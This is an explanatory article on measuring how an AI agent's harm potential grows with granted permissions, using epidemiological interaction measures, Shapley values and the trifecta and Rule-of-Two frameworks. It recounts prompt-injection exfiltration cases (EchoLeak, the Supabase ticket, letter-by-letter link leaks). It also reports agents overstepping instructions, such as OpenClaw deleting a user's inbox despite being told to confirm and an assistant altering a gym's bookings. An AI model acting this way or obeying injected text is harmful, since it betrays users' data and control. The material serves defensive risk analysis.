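# Measuring How Harm Potential Grows with Each Capability Granted to a Deployed AI Model

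## What a deployed model can be granted, and what harm potential means

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. If it does nothing more, it can cause harm only through a reader who believes a wrong answer or follows a dangerous one. Many deployers also connect the model to files, mailboxes, computers and bank cards so that it can do office work, and each connection changes what can go wrong. The system's harm potential is the set of harms it could cause in a given configuration, weighted by how likely and how large they are.

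An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and acts on the results. A tool is a function the model can call, such as "search the shared drive" or "send this message". *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (NIST, the US standards agency, 2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) uses the more common name for that software, the harness. The harness handles the exchange with the user, the calls to the model, temporary storage and the tool calls. To open a file, the model emits a request that the harness either runs or refuses, so permissions take effect largely in the harness.

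"Capability" has two meanings in this field. It often means a model's skill, for instance at writing Python. A granted capability is something the deployer lets the model do or access. For example, a model may be excellent at writing Python but have no access to anywhere it can run the code.

### One office assistant, five grants

Suppose a firm of thirty people sets up an assistant for its office manager. At first it only chats. The manager pastes in a supplier's letter, the model drafts a reply, and the manager copies the reply out. If she reads the draft, a bad one wastes a few minutes.

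The firm then adds retrieval, which searches the shared drive and the web and adds the results to the model's input. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats retrieval as a tool that mainly adds to a model's knowledge, whereas tools in general also let a model manipulate its surroundings. The assistant can now answer from the actual contracts, but it also reads web pages that strangers wrote.

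The next capability is memory, notes that the harness stores in one session and loads in later ones. The assistant's notes record which courier the manager likes, and also that a supplier has changed its bank details, whether or not that is true.

With code execution, the assistant can write and run programs, for example to reconcile two spreadsheets. A program can do whatever its account on the machine allows, which may be more than the firm intended. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists what a cloud environment may provide along with the ability to run commands: access keys and tokens, network access, and the ability to modify shared databases and settings. The paper calls this "ambient authority". Granting code execution can therefore also grant several other capabilities.

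Email access lets the assistant read the manager's inbox and send from her address. Payment access lets it spend on the company card. Banks have already detected personal AI agents at work inside customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*.

### What a grant does

A grant can contribute to harm in four ways. It can let in hostile or mistaken content, expose something valuable, allow an action, or carry an error into later sessions. The office assistant's five grants differ in which of these they do.

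| Grant | Lets content in | Exposes something valuable | Allows an action | Carries errors forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Web pages, shared documents | Contracts, salary files | Little beyond the search | Not without write access |
| Memory | Whatever earlier sessions stored | Personal details in the notes | No | Yes |
| Code execution | Downloaded packages, data files | Credentials on the machine | Any command the account allows | Altered files stay altered |
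| Email | Anything a stranger sends | Years of correspondence | Sending, deleting | Weakly, through old messages it rereads |
| Payment | Sellers' quotes and invoices | Card details, balances | Spending | Not by itself |

In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach a related division from a review of 128 papers on agent security. They grade agents on seven design dimensions, each with three illustrative levels. Memory, for example, ranges from none, to notes that last one session, to notes that persist across sessions. In their analysis, untrusted input, memory and third-party tools widen the attack surface (the number of places where an attacker can get in), while access to sensitive data and the power to act determine how bad the consequences are. They call the dimensions "conceptually orthogonal" but add that real implementations create dependencies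 between them.

Email is the plainest case of such a dependency because it does the first three things in the table at once. Anyone can put text in the inbox, the inbox is full of private material, and sending mail can carry that material out. Researchers who study data theft have a name for this combination. Counting email as one capability is therefore a choice of unit. The permission tree in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (2026) has separate entries for reading the inbox, searching it, drafting a reply and sending, and it splits payment into viewing saved cards and making payments. By that count, the same office assistant holds nine grants instead of five.

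Capabilities can also be divided by trust. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) treats an email client's contacts and drafts as trusted because the client manages them, and incoming mail and attachments as untrusted because outsiders can write them. No single way of dividing capabilities is correct, but a claim like "email adds more risk than payment" is ambiguous without a stated division. An experiment that switches all email capabilities on or off together measures their combined effect.

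### How far a permission reaches

Two firms can both give a model access to email and end up with very different systems, because each permission has a scope: read or write, one folder or all of them, a short list of recipients or anyone, a spending cap or any sum. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, states that privileges "directly determine the level of risk" an agent can introduce. Its examples of excessive privileges are mostly about scope, such as a calendar bot that can see every meeting in the organisation when it needs only those of the person asking, or an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

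Harnesses increasingly let the deployer set scope directly. *Agentao* (2026) describes one with three modes. Read-only mode denies anything that changes data, a second mode allows controlled edits inside one project and asks before broad shell or network actions, and full-access mode keeps checks only for high-risk actions. Hua and colleagues wrote finer-grained, machine-checkable rules that allow email only to listed recipients and payments only to approved merchants, cap each payment, and limit cumulative amounts. A cap on each payment does not limit the total loss. If the office assistant has a cap of 200 euros per payment and no cumulative limit, a thief can still take 10,000 euros in fifty payments.

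Scope also becomes outdated. In a hypothetical case from the agencies, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only on the day of deployment. An attacker who later compromises a minor tool in the workflow gains all of this access, and can modify contracts and approve payments. A bare list of permissions omits both the caps and the date of the last review.

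### Three routes to harm

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for an early agent that operated a web browser, sorted risks by whether the user, the website or the model is "misaligned". The same categories work for the office assistant.

Misuse by the user is the simplest route to harm. Someone with legitimate access asks for something harmful, and the agent does it. The cyber agencies imagine a software-update agent with broad write access to company devices. An insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it.

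In an attack through content, the attacker has no access to the agent and needs only a way to put text in front of it. The usual method is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the model reads to make it act for someone other than its user. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call prompt injection *indirect* only when the instructions sit in external material, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output, that the application itself passes to the model. They note that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker extract data by sending a single crafted email, without logging in or needing the victim to click anything.

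Content can also mislead a model without giving it orders, as a false invoice can. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models money to spend with simulated sellers across 80 payment tasks, and nine of the models fell for a seller's trap at least once. Most of the scams that worked were simple, with repeat charges and quotes above the list price making up 79% of them.

The third route requires no ill will. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her mail anyway. According to her post, quoted in Fortune (2026), she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Her explanation, recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, is that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction, which shortens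 a long working history. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed a less serious case from ABC News, in which an assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list and could not undo the change.

These routes overlap. OpenAI's document classes prompt injection as a model mistake, because the model errs when it obeys a stranger's email. NIST adds backdoors, which are hidden behaviours deliberately planted in the model. Separating the routes is still useful because a change in permissions can close one and leave another open. For example, removing web search from the office assistant closes a channel for attackers but does not stop a dishonest employee from misusing it.

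### Rates, and harm that has actually happened

Researchers mostly report either the harm rate or the attack success rate. The harm rate is the share of test runs that end in a defined harmful outcome, and it can be measured without an attacker. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a test.

Both depend heavily on choices the tester makes. OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. The user could reverse eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The harm rate on these runs is therefore 13% or 5%, depending on whether quickly reversible errors count as harm. For prompt injection, OpenAI used 31 scenarios and measured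 62% susceptibility with no mitigations, 47% with protective prompting alone and 23% for the final model. Because it had picked scenarios that had worked against earlier versions of the model, these figures are useful for comparing safeguards but are weak evidence of how often a customer would have problems.

Realised harm is harm that a real party has suffered, while demonstrated harm is harm that a test has shown to be possible. EchoLeak is a demonstrated harm, since Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list suffered a small realised harm. Sources can disagree about whether a harm was realised. The summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated,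 reports that hundreds of Yue's emails were deleted, while the AI Incident Database reports only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

### Exposure, probability and severity

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define risk as a combination of "likelihood, exposure, and impact". One way to make that precise is to let exposure be how often the system meets the conditions for a given harm, probability the chance that one such encounter ends in harm, and severity the size of the loss when it does. The expected harm over a month is then

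$$H = \sum_i E_i \, p_i \, S_i$$

where the sum runs over kinds of harm $i$ (not over grants), $E_i$ is the number of encounters in the month, $p_i$ the probability and $S_i$ the average severity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the office assistant opens 500 emails a month from outside the firm, and one in a thousand contains planted instructions to pay somebody, for an average of 0.5 hostile emails a month. If the model obeys one in ten, and each success costs 2,000 euros, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × 2,000, or 100 euros a month. Adding a web search that brings in an average of 0.5 hostile pages a month doubles the expected loss, if the model obeys instructions on web pages at the same rate. Cutting the payment cap to 200 euros divides the loss by ten, as long as the thief gets only one payment per success. The attack success rate is 10% in every case, even though the expected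 loss changes.

The three parts are also not fully independent. A higher spending cap makes the assistant a more attractive target, which could raise exposure along with severity. An average loss of 100 euros a month could come from small, regular losses or from one ruinous theft every few decades, and a firm would have reason to treat these two cases differently.

The probability of harm depends on more than permissions. OpenAI estimated that having Operator ask the user to confirm consequential actions cut the risk from its mistakes by about 90%, while its browser permissions stayed the same. The probability also depends on the model. Chen and colleagues estimated that Claude Fable 5.2 wasted $21 of every $100 spent and GPT-6 Luna about $71, counting both poor research answers and payment errors. An estimate of "the risk of payment access" therefore applies only to the model and harness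 that were tested.

That makes the firm's practical problem harder than the cyber agencies' sentence about privileges suggests. The agencies advise testing agents under changes in tools, models and access, and NIST has asked the public how risks vary with tool use, among other things. The first question is whether the firm can isolate the contribution of each grant, for example by removing email while holding the model, the harness and everything else fixed, and measuring how much the harm falls. The second is how the contributions combine. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that safe components can interact unsafely once a model chains them together. If the firm has measured its assistant with email alone and with payment alone, it still has to find out whether those results predict what happens when the assistant has both.

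## What it means for harms to add or to multiply

If the firm has tested an assistant with memory alone and with payment access alone, it needs a rule for combining the two results to predict the risk of granting both. The usual rules are addition and multiplication, and their predictions from the same data can differ by a factor of two or more. Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem with pairs of causes such as smoking and asbestos, and most of the arithmetic below comes from them.

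### The risk of a set of grants

Let $S$ be the set of grants a system holds and $R(S)$ its risk when it holds exactly those. Risk here will mean the harm rate, though expected monthly loss would also work. The baseline $R(\varnothing)$ is the risk with no grants at all. The marginal contribution of a grant $i$ is the change in risk when the firm adds it to a system that already holds $S$:

$$\Delta_i(S) = R(S \cup \{i\}) - R(S)$$

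Suppose the harm is that the firm's money goes to the wrong account, and the firm tests its assistant on the same office tasks in four configurations. The rates in this table are invented.

| | No payment access | Payment access |
|---|---|---|
| **No memory** | 1% | 4% |
| **Memory** | 3% | 12% |

The baseline is above zero because the office manager can still pay a wrong account herself on the assistant's advice. Memory adds 2 percentage points without payment access and 8 with it. Payment access adds 3 points without memory and 9 with it. The risk of memory therefore has no single value, and testers can correctly report either 2 points, by adding memory to a bare chatbot, or 8, by removing it from the full system.

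$R(S)$ is the risk that would result from setting the grants to $S$ and changing nothing else. Comparing departments that already hold different grants does not measure it, because the department with payment access may also have a stronger model or more careful staff. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) makes the same point with a housing programme for homeless adults. Researchers can assign the programme at random, but not employment. If the programme works better for people with jobs, employment may only be a stand-in for mental health, and finding someone a job might not improve the programme's effect.

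### Three predictions from the same table

Under the additive rule, memory adds 2 points to the 1% baseline and payment adds 3, so the joint rate should be 6%. Under the multiplicative rule, memory triples the baseline and payment quadruples it, so the joint rate should be 3 × 4 × 1%, or 12%.

A third rule treats the background risk, memory and payment as independent causes, any of which can produce the harm without the others. A run then ends well only if it escapes all of them, which gives

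$$1 - \frac{(1-0.03)(1-0.04)}{1-0.01} \approx 5.9\%$$

This is slightly below the additive figure because a run that two causes would each have spoiled counts only once. The difference matters mainly at high rates. With a baseline of zero and separate rates of 60% and 70%, addition gives an impossible 130%, while independent causes give 88%. Prompt-injection tests can produce rates in that range, as OpenAI's did for Operator without mitigations.

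The invented joint rate of 12% is what multiplication predicts and twice what addition predicts. The interaction contrast measures the departure from addition:

$$IC = R(\text{both}) - R(\text{memory}) - R(\text{payment}) + R(\varnothing) = 12 - 3 - 4 + 1 = 6 \text{ points}$$

Epidemiologists often have only risk ratios, which are rates divided by the baseline rate. From these they compute the relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI), which equals the contrast divided by the baseline rate. Here the ratios are 12, 3 and 4, so the RERI is 12 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 6. This matches the contrast in percentage points only because the invented baseline is 1%. In an example from VanderWeele and Knol, the contrast is 2 percentage points for both men and women, but the RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women because the women's baseline is half as high. The RERI therefore has the same sign as the contrast,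 but the contrast's size can't be calculated from it without the baseline rate.

If the table's harm rate for the assistant with both grants were 6% instead, the contrast would be zero and the harms would be additive. But 6% is half of the 12% that multiplication predicts, so the two grants would interact negatively on the ratio scale. Both descriptions are correct. As VanderWeele and Knol explain, if both factors affect the outcome, the absence of interaction on one scale implies its presence on the other. Readers therefore learn very little from a report that two permissions "interact" unless it names the scale.

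Real data often fall between the two rules. In the lung cancer figures that VanderWeele and Knol use, the risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The risk for the last group would be about 1.5% if the effects added and about 5.8% if they multiplied.

### Which scale a decision needs

The additive scale is usually the right one for deciding what to take away. Suppose the firm has two groups of assistants with payment access, one with memory and one without, and can withdraw payment access from only one group. Each group handles 1,000 tasks a month. In the invented table, withdrawing payment access prevents 90 harms a month in the group with memory and 30 in the group without. The risk ratio for payment access is 4 in both groups, so it doesn't help the firm choose between them.

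Comparing risk ratios can even lead to the wrong priorities. Asbestos multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 6.1 in non-smokers and by 4.7 in smokers, but it added 0.56 percentage points for non-smokers and 3.55 for smokers, so removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives. VanderWeele and Knol also warn that risk ratios could falsely reassure carriers of factor V Leiden, a clotting mutation, about oral contraceptives. The contraceptives multiply risk by about the same factor with or without the mutation, but carriers start from roughly seven times the risk, so their absolute increase is much larger.

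They recommend reporting results on both the additive and multiplicative scales and, better still, the underlying risks, from which a reader can compute any measure. This is not standard practice even in epidemiology. In a sample of 75 studies from leading journals, 61% assessed interaction or effect modification and only one reported an additive measure, very likely because standard software prints the multiplicative one by default. The equivalent for agent tests is to publish the harm rate and number of runs for every configuration.

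One kind of interaction appears whether harm rates are compared as differences or as ratios. For example, if memory lowered the harm rate of an assistant without payment access but raised it for one with access, both scales would show the reversal. The practical advice would also change, from removing memory where it does most harm to keeping it in the assistant without payment access and removing it from the other.

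### Why harms might follow either rule

The formula for expected harm in the previous section suggests that the effects of grants tend to add when the grants open separate routes to the same harm, as email and web search did in the earlier example. The effects tend to multiply when the grants act on successive steps of one route.

The invented table exactly fits a two-step route in which the assistant first gets a supplier's bank details wrong and the error then leads to a wrong payment. The chance of the error is 10% without memory and 30% with it, because an old error can come back. Without payment access, the error leads to a wrong payment 10% of the time, since the manager usually notices. With payment access, it does so 40% of the time. Multiplying the chances of the two steps gives a 1% chance of a wrong payment with neither capability, 3% with memory alone, 4% with payment access alone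 and 12% with both.

In this story, memory affects only the belief step and payment access affects only the payment step, yet the contrast is still 6 points. VanderWeele and Knol build a similar example from two independent stages of a disease to show that a statistical interaction need not mean that two causes physically act on each other. They also caution against inferring the mechanism from a good fit to multiplication, which is compatible with two separate steps or with a single step on which the causes act together. To tell these apart, a tester would have to examine what happened during the runs, for instance by recording how often the assistant held the false belief.

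The rates do support a narrower conclusion, that some runs go wrong only when the model has both grants. If each run were replayed with the same task and random choices but different grants, at most 3% would go wrong with memory alone, 4% with payment alone and 1% with neither. Even if these were all different runs, they would account for only 8 of the 12 percentage points seen with both grants. So at least 4% of runs must go wrong with both grants and in no other configuration. VanderWeele and Knol express this as a threshold, where a RERI above 2 is enough to establish that such cases exist, provided that nothing confounds the comparison.

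The threshold drops to zero if neither grant ever prevents the harm, because runs that fail at baseline would then also fail with either grant. That assumption is safe for smoking and lung cancer but doubtful for memory, since a stored note with the supplier's correct account number could expose a false invoice. None of this proves that the harm is impossible without both permissions, because that depends on what the harness allows rather than on rates.

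### When the baseline is zero

Ratios are undefined when the baseline is zero, as it often is in agent tests. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, compared agents that could transfer funds with a text-only control that could not. If the harm is an unauthorised transfer by the agent itself, the control's rate is necessarily zero. The multiplicative prediction is then undefined too, because it has the baseline in its denominator. The interaction contrast can still be calculated. If the rate is 0% with neither capability, 0% with one, 4% with the other and 12% with both, the contrast is 8 percentage points.

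A measured harm rate of zero can also come from too few runs. If a tester sees no harm in 400 baseline runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. If the joint rate is 12%, the risk ratio could be 16 or 16,000. Replacing the zero with a small number makes the division possible, but the ratio then depends mainly on which number the tester picked.

High rates cause the opposite problem, because no rate can exceed 100%. If one grant already brings the harm rate to 80%, a second can multiply it by at most 1.25. A low joint effect in such a test may therefore reflect the ceiling rather than any protective effect. *ClawsBench* (2026) offers the ceiling as an explanation for negative interactions in agents' task success.

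### One number per grant

A firm may still want a single figure for each grant, for instance to divide a security budget. Game theory has a standard method for this, which Lloyd Shapley developed to divide a group's earnings among members whose usefulness depends on who else is there. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, puts the players in a random order, credits each with what they add to the earnings of those already present, and averages over all orders.

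With grants as the players and $v(S) = R(S) - R(\varnothing)$ as the earnings, the formula, as in MathWorld's *Shapley Value*, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the full set of $n$ grants. The fraction is the chance that exactly the grants in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

Memory and payment can be added in two orders. If memory comes first, it adds 2 percentage points and payment then adds 9. If payment comes first, it adds 3 and memory then adds 8. The averages, 5 points for memory and 6 for payment, are their Shapley values. Shapley values always sum to the total change, which here is the 11-point rise from 1% to 12%. The two simpler methods give different totals here. Adding each grant separately to the bare system gives 2 + 3 = 5 points, and removing each separately from the full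 system gives 8 + 9 = 17.

Several AI researchers already use the method. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides risk above a safe baseline among the individual actions that led to it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the estimated effect of AI on cyber risk among risk factors, some of which get negative shares. *AgentSHAP* (2025) is the closest to the question of permissions because it treats an agent's tools as the players, but it explains the agent's responses rather than its harms.

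Shapley values are averages, so the interaction cannot be recovered from them alone. Suppose a second invented assistant has harm rates of 1% with neither grant, 6% with memory, 7% with payment access and 12% with both. Its harms are exactly additive, and its Shapley values are again 5 points for memory and 6 for payment. But removing payment access lowers the harm rate to 6% for this assistant and to 3% for the original one. In the original table, the method split the 6-point interaction equally, adding 3 points to each grant's separate effect.

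A grant's Shapley value is its fair share of the total risk and should not be read as the benefit of removing that grant. In Shapley's example of glove traders, a left and a right glove sell for a dollar as a pair, and an odd glove is worthless. If one trader has a left glove and two others each have a right one, the owner of the left glove gets about 67 cents and the other two get about 17 cents each. Now suppose a theft needs one way for an attacker's text to come in and one way for money to go out, and an assistant has two interchangeable ways in and one way out. By the same arithmetic, each way in gets a sixth of the risk, but closing only one of them prevents no thefts if the attacker can use the other.

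*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes an extension that gives pairs of players their own shares. Applied to the invented table, it assigns 2 points to memory, 3 to payment and 6 to the pair. This is more informative, but with only two grants it restates the four rates.

### What the experiment costs

A factorial experiment tests combinations of grants to estimate their joint effects. Each extra grant doubles the number of configurations, so the office assistant's five grants give 2⁵ = 32. Such experiments are feasible. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested all eight combinations of three tools, although it measured how well the agent translated mathematics, not how much harm it did.

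Industrial statisticians often save effort by testing a chosen fraction of the combinations. *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* (Box and Hunter, 1961) shows how to choose 16 of the 32. The design scores each grant +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off. It includes all 16 combinations of retrieval, memory, code execution and email, and sets payment's score in each to the product of the other four scores. This half-fraction keeps the effects of single grants and pairs separate from one another, but it cannot separate the interaction between any two grants from the interaction among the other three. For example, the product of the scores for retrieval and memory equals the product for code execution, email and payment in all 16 configurations.

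Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a harm occurs in 16% of runs when code, email and payment are all on, and never otherwise. Among the 16 configurations, the tester will see it in two: the one with just those three grants and the one with all five. Retrieval and memory are both off in the first and both on in the second. A tester who ignores three-way effects will therefore find an 8-point interaction between retrieval and memory, which have nothing to do with the harm, and another of the same size between code and email.

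The saving depends on Box and Hunter's explicit assumption that interactions of three or more factors can often be "hopefully supposed to be negligible". They justify it by noting that many responses vary smoothly, for example with a continuous variable. The assumption is less safe for permissions, because a missing permission can block a chain of actions completely. Testing the other 16 configurations resolves the confusion, because the false interaction comes out at −8 points in that half and cancels the one in the first half, but the tester has then run all 32. With only four grants, a half-fraction of eight configurations confuses pair interactions with one another. NIST's statistics handbook describes how testing four more configurations can separate all the pair interactions that involve one chosen factor, such as payment.

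The number of configurations is only part of the cost, because each one needs many runs. To detect the 6-point contrast in the memory and payment table, with a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of success, the usual approximation for the runs per cell is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \sum p(1-p)}{IC^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.183}{0.06^2} \approx 400$$

where the sum runs over the four harm rates. That makes 1,600 runs for one pair of grants. Measuring the same contrast separately under all eight settings of the other three grants would take 12,800. If the firm needs only the average over those settings, and the rates are similar across them, 50 runs in each of the 32 configurations will do, which is 1,600 again. A half-fraction would need 100 runs in each of 16, also 1,600. So the half-fraction saves the work of setting up configurations but does not reduce the number of runs.

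Detecting an interaction takes a larger sample than detecting a single effect of the same size, as VanderWeele and Knol note. Detecting the 3-point effect of payment alone takes about 420 runs in each of two cells. Detecting a 3-point interaction contrast, with a joint rate of 9%, takes about 1,400 runs in each of four cells.

Even with the 400-run experiment, the tester would have little basis for saying that the harms multiply, though they could say that the harms more than add. If the observed rates matched the table exactly, the 95% interval for the contrast would run from about 2 to 10 points, enough to reject addition. On the ratio scale, the true joint rate could be between 0.3 and 3.5 times the multiplicative prediction.

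Using the same tasks in every configuration helps. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends comparing systems item by item, because the differences are less uncertain when the systems' scores on the same items are correlated. But 400 runs made up of 20 tasks repeated 20 times mostly give information about those 20 tasks, and the formula above assumes independent runs.

Rare harms require many more runs. If every rate in the table were a hundred times lower, with a baseline of one in 10,000, the same calculation would give about 44,000 runs per cell. A tester can raise the rates by planting an attack in every run, but the experiment then measures how often attacks succeed, not how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

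## Harms that need several permissions at once

In the invented table, memory and payment access each raised the harm rate on their own. By contrast, a conjunctive harm requires two or more particular capabilities together, so testing them one at a time does not reveal it. The best-known example is data theft through an agent.

### Three legs of a data theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warned users against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. In one example, an attacker emails someone's assistant and tells it to forward the owner's password-reset messages to the attacker, then delete them. A language model cannot reliably tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's, because both reach it in one sequence of text. The assistant may therefore forward the messages.

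Removing any one of the three capabilities stops this theft. If the assistant cannot read untrusted content, the attacker's email never reaches the model. If it has no access to private data, the model may follow the email's instructions but has nothing worth sending. If it cannot communicate externally, the model may follow the instructions and even collect the messages, but it cannot send them to the attacker.

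Willison prefers to remove a capability rather than filter out attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 95% of hostile emails and each email has an independent chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 20 has a 64% chance of at least one success. Vendors have usually responded to reported thefts by closing the outward channel. For example, OpenAI's Lockdown Mode of June 2026 limits ChatGPT's outbound network requests. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that planted instructions can still reach the model in this mode and distort its answers.

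It can be hard to tell from a list of permissions whether an agent can send data to an outsider. Supabase, a database service, has a connector that lets a coding agent query a customer's database. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, relays an attack in which an attacker files a support ticket that tells the agent to copy secret access tokens into the ticket, where the attacker can read them. The tokens leak through an ordinary database write, which read-only mode prevents.

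In one case, Claude could visit only web addresses typed by the user, returned by a search or found on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and tricked Claude into spelling out private details by following the links one at a time. Willison reported in July 2026 that Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following links on fetched pages.

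### At most two properties per session

The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers a wider range of harms from prompt injection. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse such attacks, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
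- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as by deleting a file or paying an invoice. If a task needs all three properties and the agent cannot start a new session with an empty context, Meta says the agent should not operate autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision through human approval or another reliable check. Meta based this rule on Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which tells browser developers not to combine all three of untrustworthy inputs, a programming language prone to memory errors, and high privilege.

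Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical email assistant that receives a hostile message. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no sensitive data. The developer can remove C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. The restrictions that remove A and C keep email access but narrow its scope.

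Requiring human approval is a weaker safeguard than withholding a permission. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers supervised a coding agent, and the experimenters replaced one of its permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. According to Willison, only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic estimated that its automatic reviewer, which it was promoting at the time, would have blocked 89% of those commands. If that refusal rate were typical, adding a human supervisor to an agent with all three properties would leave most of the risk in place.

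The order of events also matters. Meta allows an agent to browse the web and then gain access to internal systems, provided it loses the ability to communicate. Suppose instead that the office assistant reads the salary file, gives up access to it and then goes online. It now has only permissions A and C, but the salaries are still in its context, and a hostile web page could contain instructions to send them to an attacker.

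Memory can defeat the limit in a similar way, because the limit applies to one session at a time. In one session, the office assistant might read a hostile web page and the firm's files, with no way to send anything out, and save a note containing the attacker's instructions. In the next, it might have access to email and read only trusted material apart from the note. Each session appears to satisfy the rule. In a commentary on Meta's post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a blogger asks whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state. If it does, the first session already had all three properties.

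### Is untrusted input plus action enough?

Meta's original diagram labelled every overlap between two properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, liked the rule but objected to that label for A and C, because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage even without private data. He also thought an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

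Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, but "not with any systems that matter". Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply preserves the rule, but it makes B partly a judgement about severity. For example, an office assistant with web search and payment access has all three properties from only two permissions. Web search supplies A, and payment access supplies both B and C because the firm's bank account is a sensitive system. A firm that counts permissions instead of properties would wrongly conclude that it had stayed within the limit.

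It seems clearer to treat data theft and injected payments as separate harms. Data theft needs three capabilities, and an injected payment needs two. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) makes nearly the same division, arguing that a harmful prompt injection must either move private data somewhere unauthorised or let untrusted content trigger a capability that the agent should not have used. *AgentRedBench* (2026) describes the usual pattern in business software, where hostile content enters when the agent reads from one service and the harm occurs when it writes to another.

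### Deletion without an attacker

Neither rule prevents an agent from deleting the wrong thing by mistake. Summer Yue's agent started deleting her inbox without being prompted by a hostile email, and blocking it from sending data out would not have protected her messages. The Rule of Two also allows an agent that reads mail only from trusted senders but can delete all of it. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the threats that the rule does not address.

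An agent with access to an ordinary inbox, which accepts mail from strangers, has all three properties, so the rule would have required supervision. Yue had tried to supervise the agent by telling it to confirm before acting. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in its files, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Both measures depended on the model following written instructions. A harness that blocked every deletion until Yue clicked to approve it would have worked regardless of what the model remembered.

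### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Cosimo Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) models conjunctive harms with a directed hypergraph, a graph in which an arrow can start from several points at once instead of only one. Each point is a capability, and each arrow is a rule $(S, T)$, meaning that a system with every capability in $S$ also gains those in $T$.

The closure of a set of capabilities $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, is everything a system can reach from $A$ by applying the rules until they produce nothing new. In Spera's illustration, a travel assistant starts with two capabilities, interpreting a request and reading the customer's profile, and reaches all 12 in five rounds. The last is a discount package, available only once the assistant can book the flight, the hotel and the insurance.

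Some capabilities are forbidden, and a set is safe if its closure contains none of them. The theorem states that two safe sets can form an unsafe set when combined. The smallest example has three points. For the office assistant, let $u_1$ be reading customer files, $u_2$ sending mail outside the firm, and $f$, the forbidden one, getting customer data out of the firm. Lines from $u_1$ and $u_2$ meet at a junction, and one arrow runs from the junction to $f$. Then

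$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \quad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \quad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$$

Each capability is safe alone, and the two together are not.

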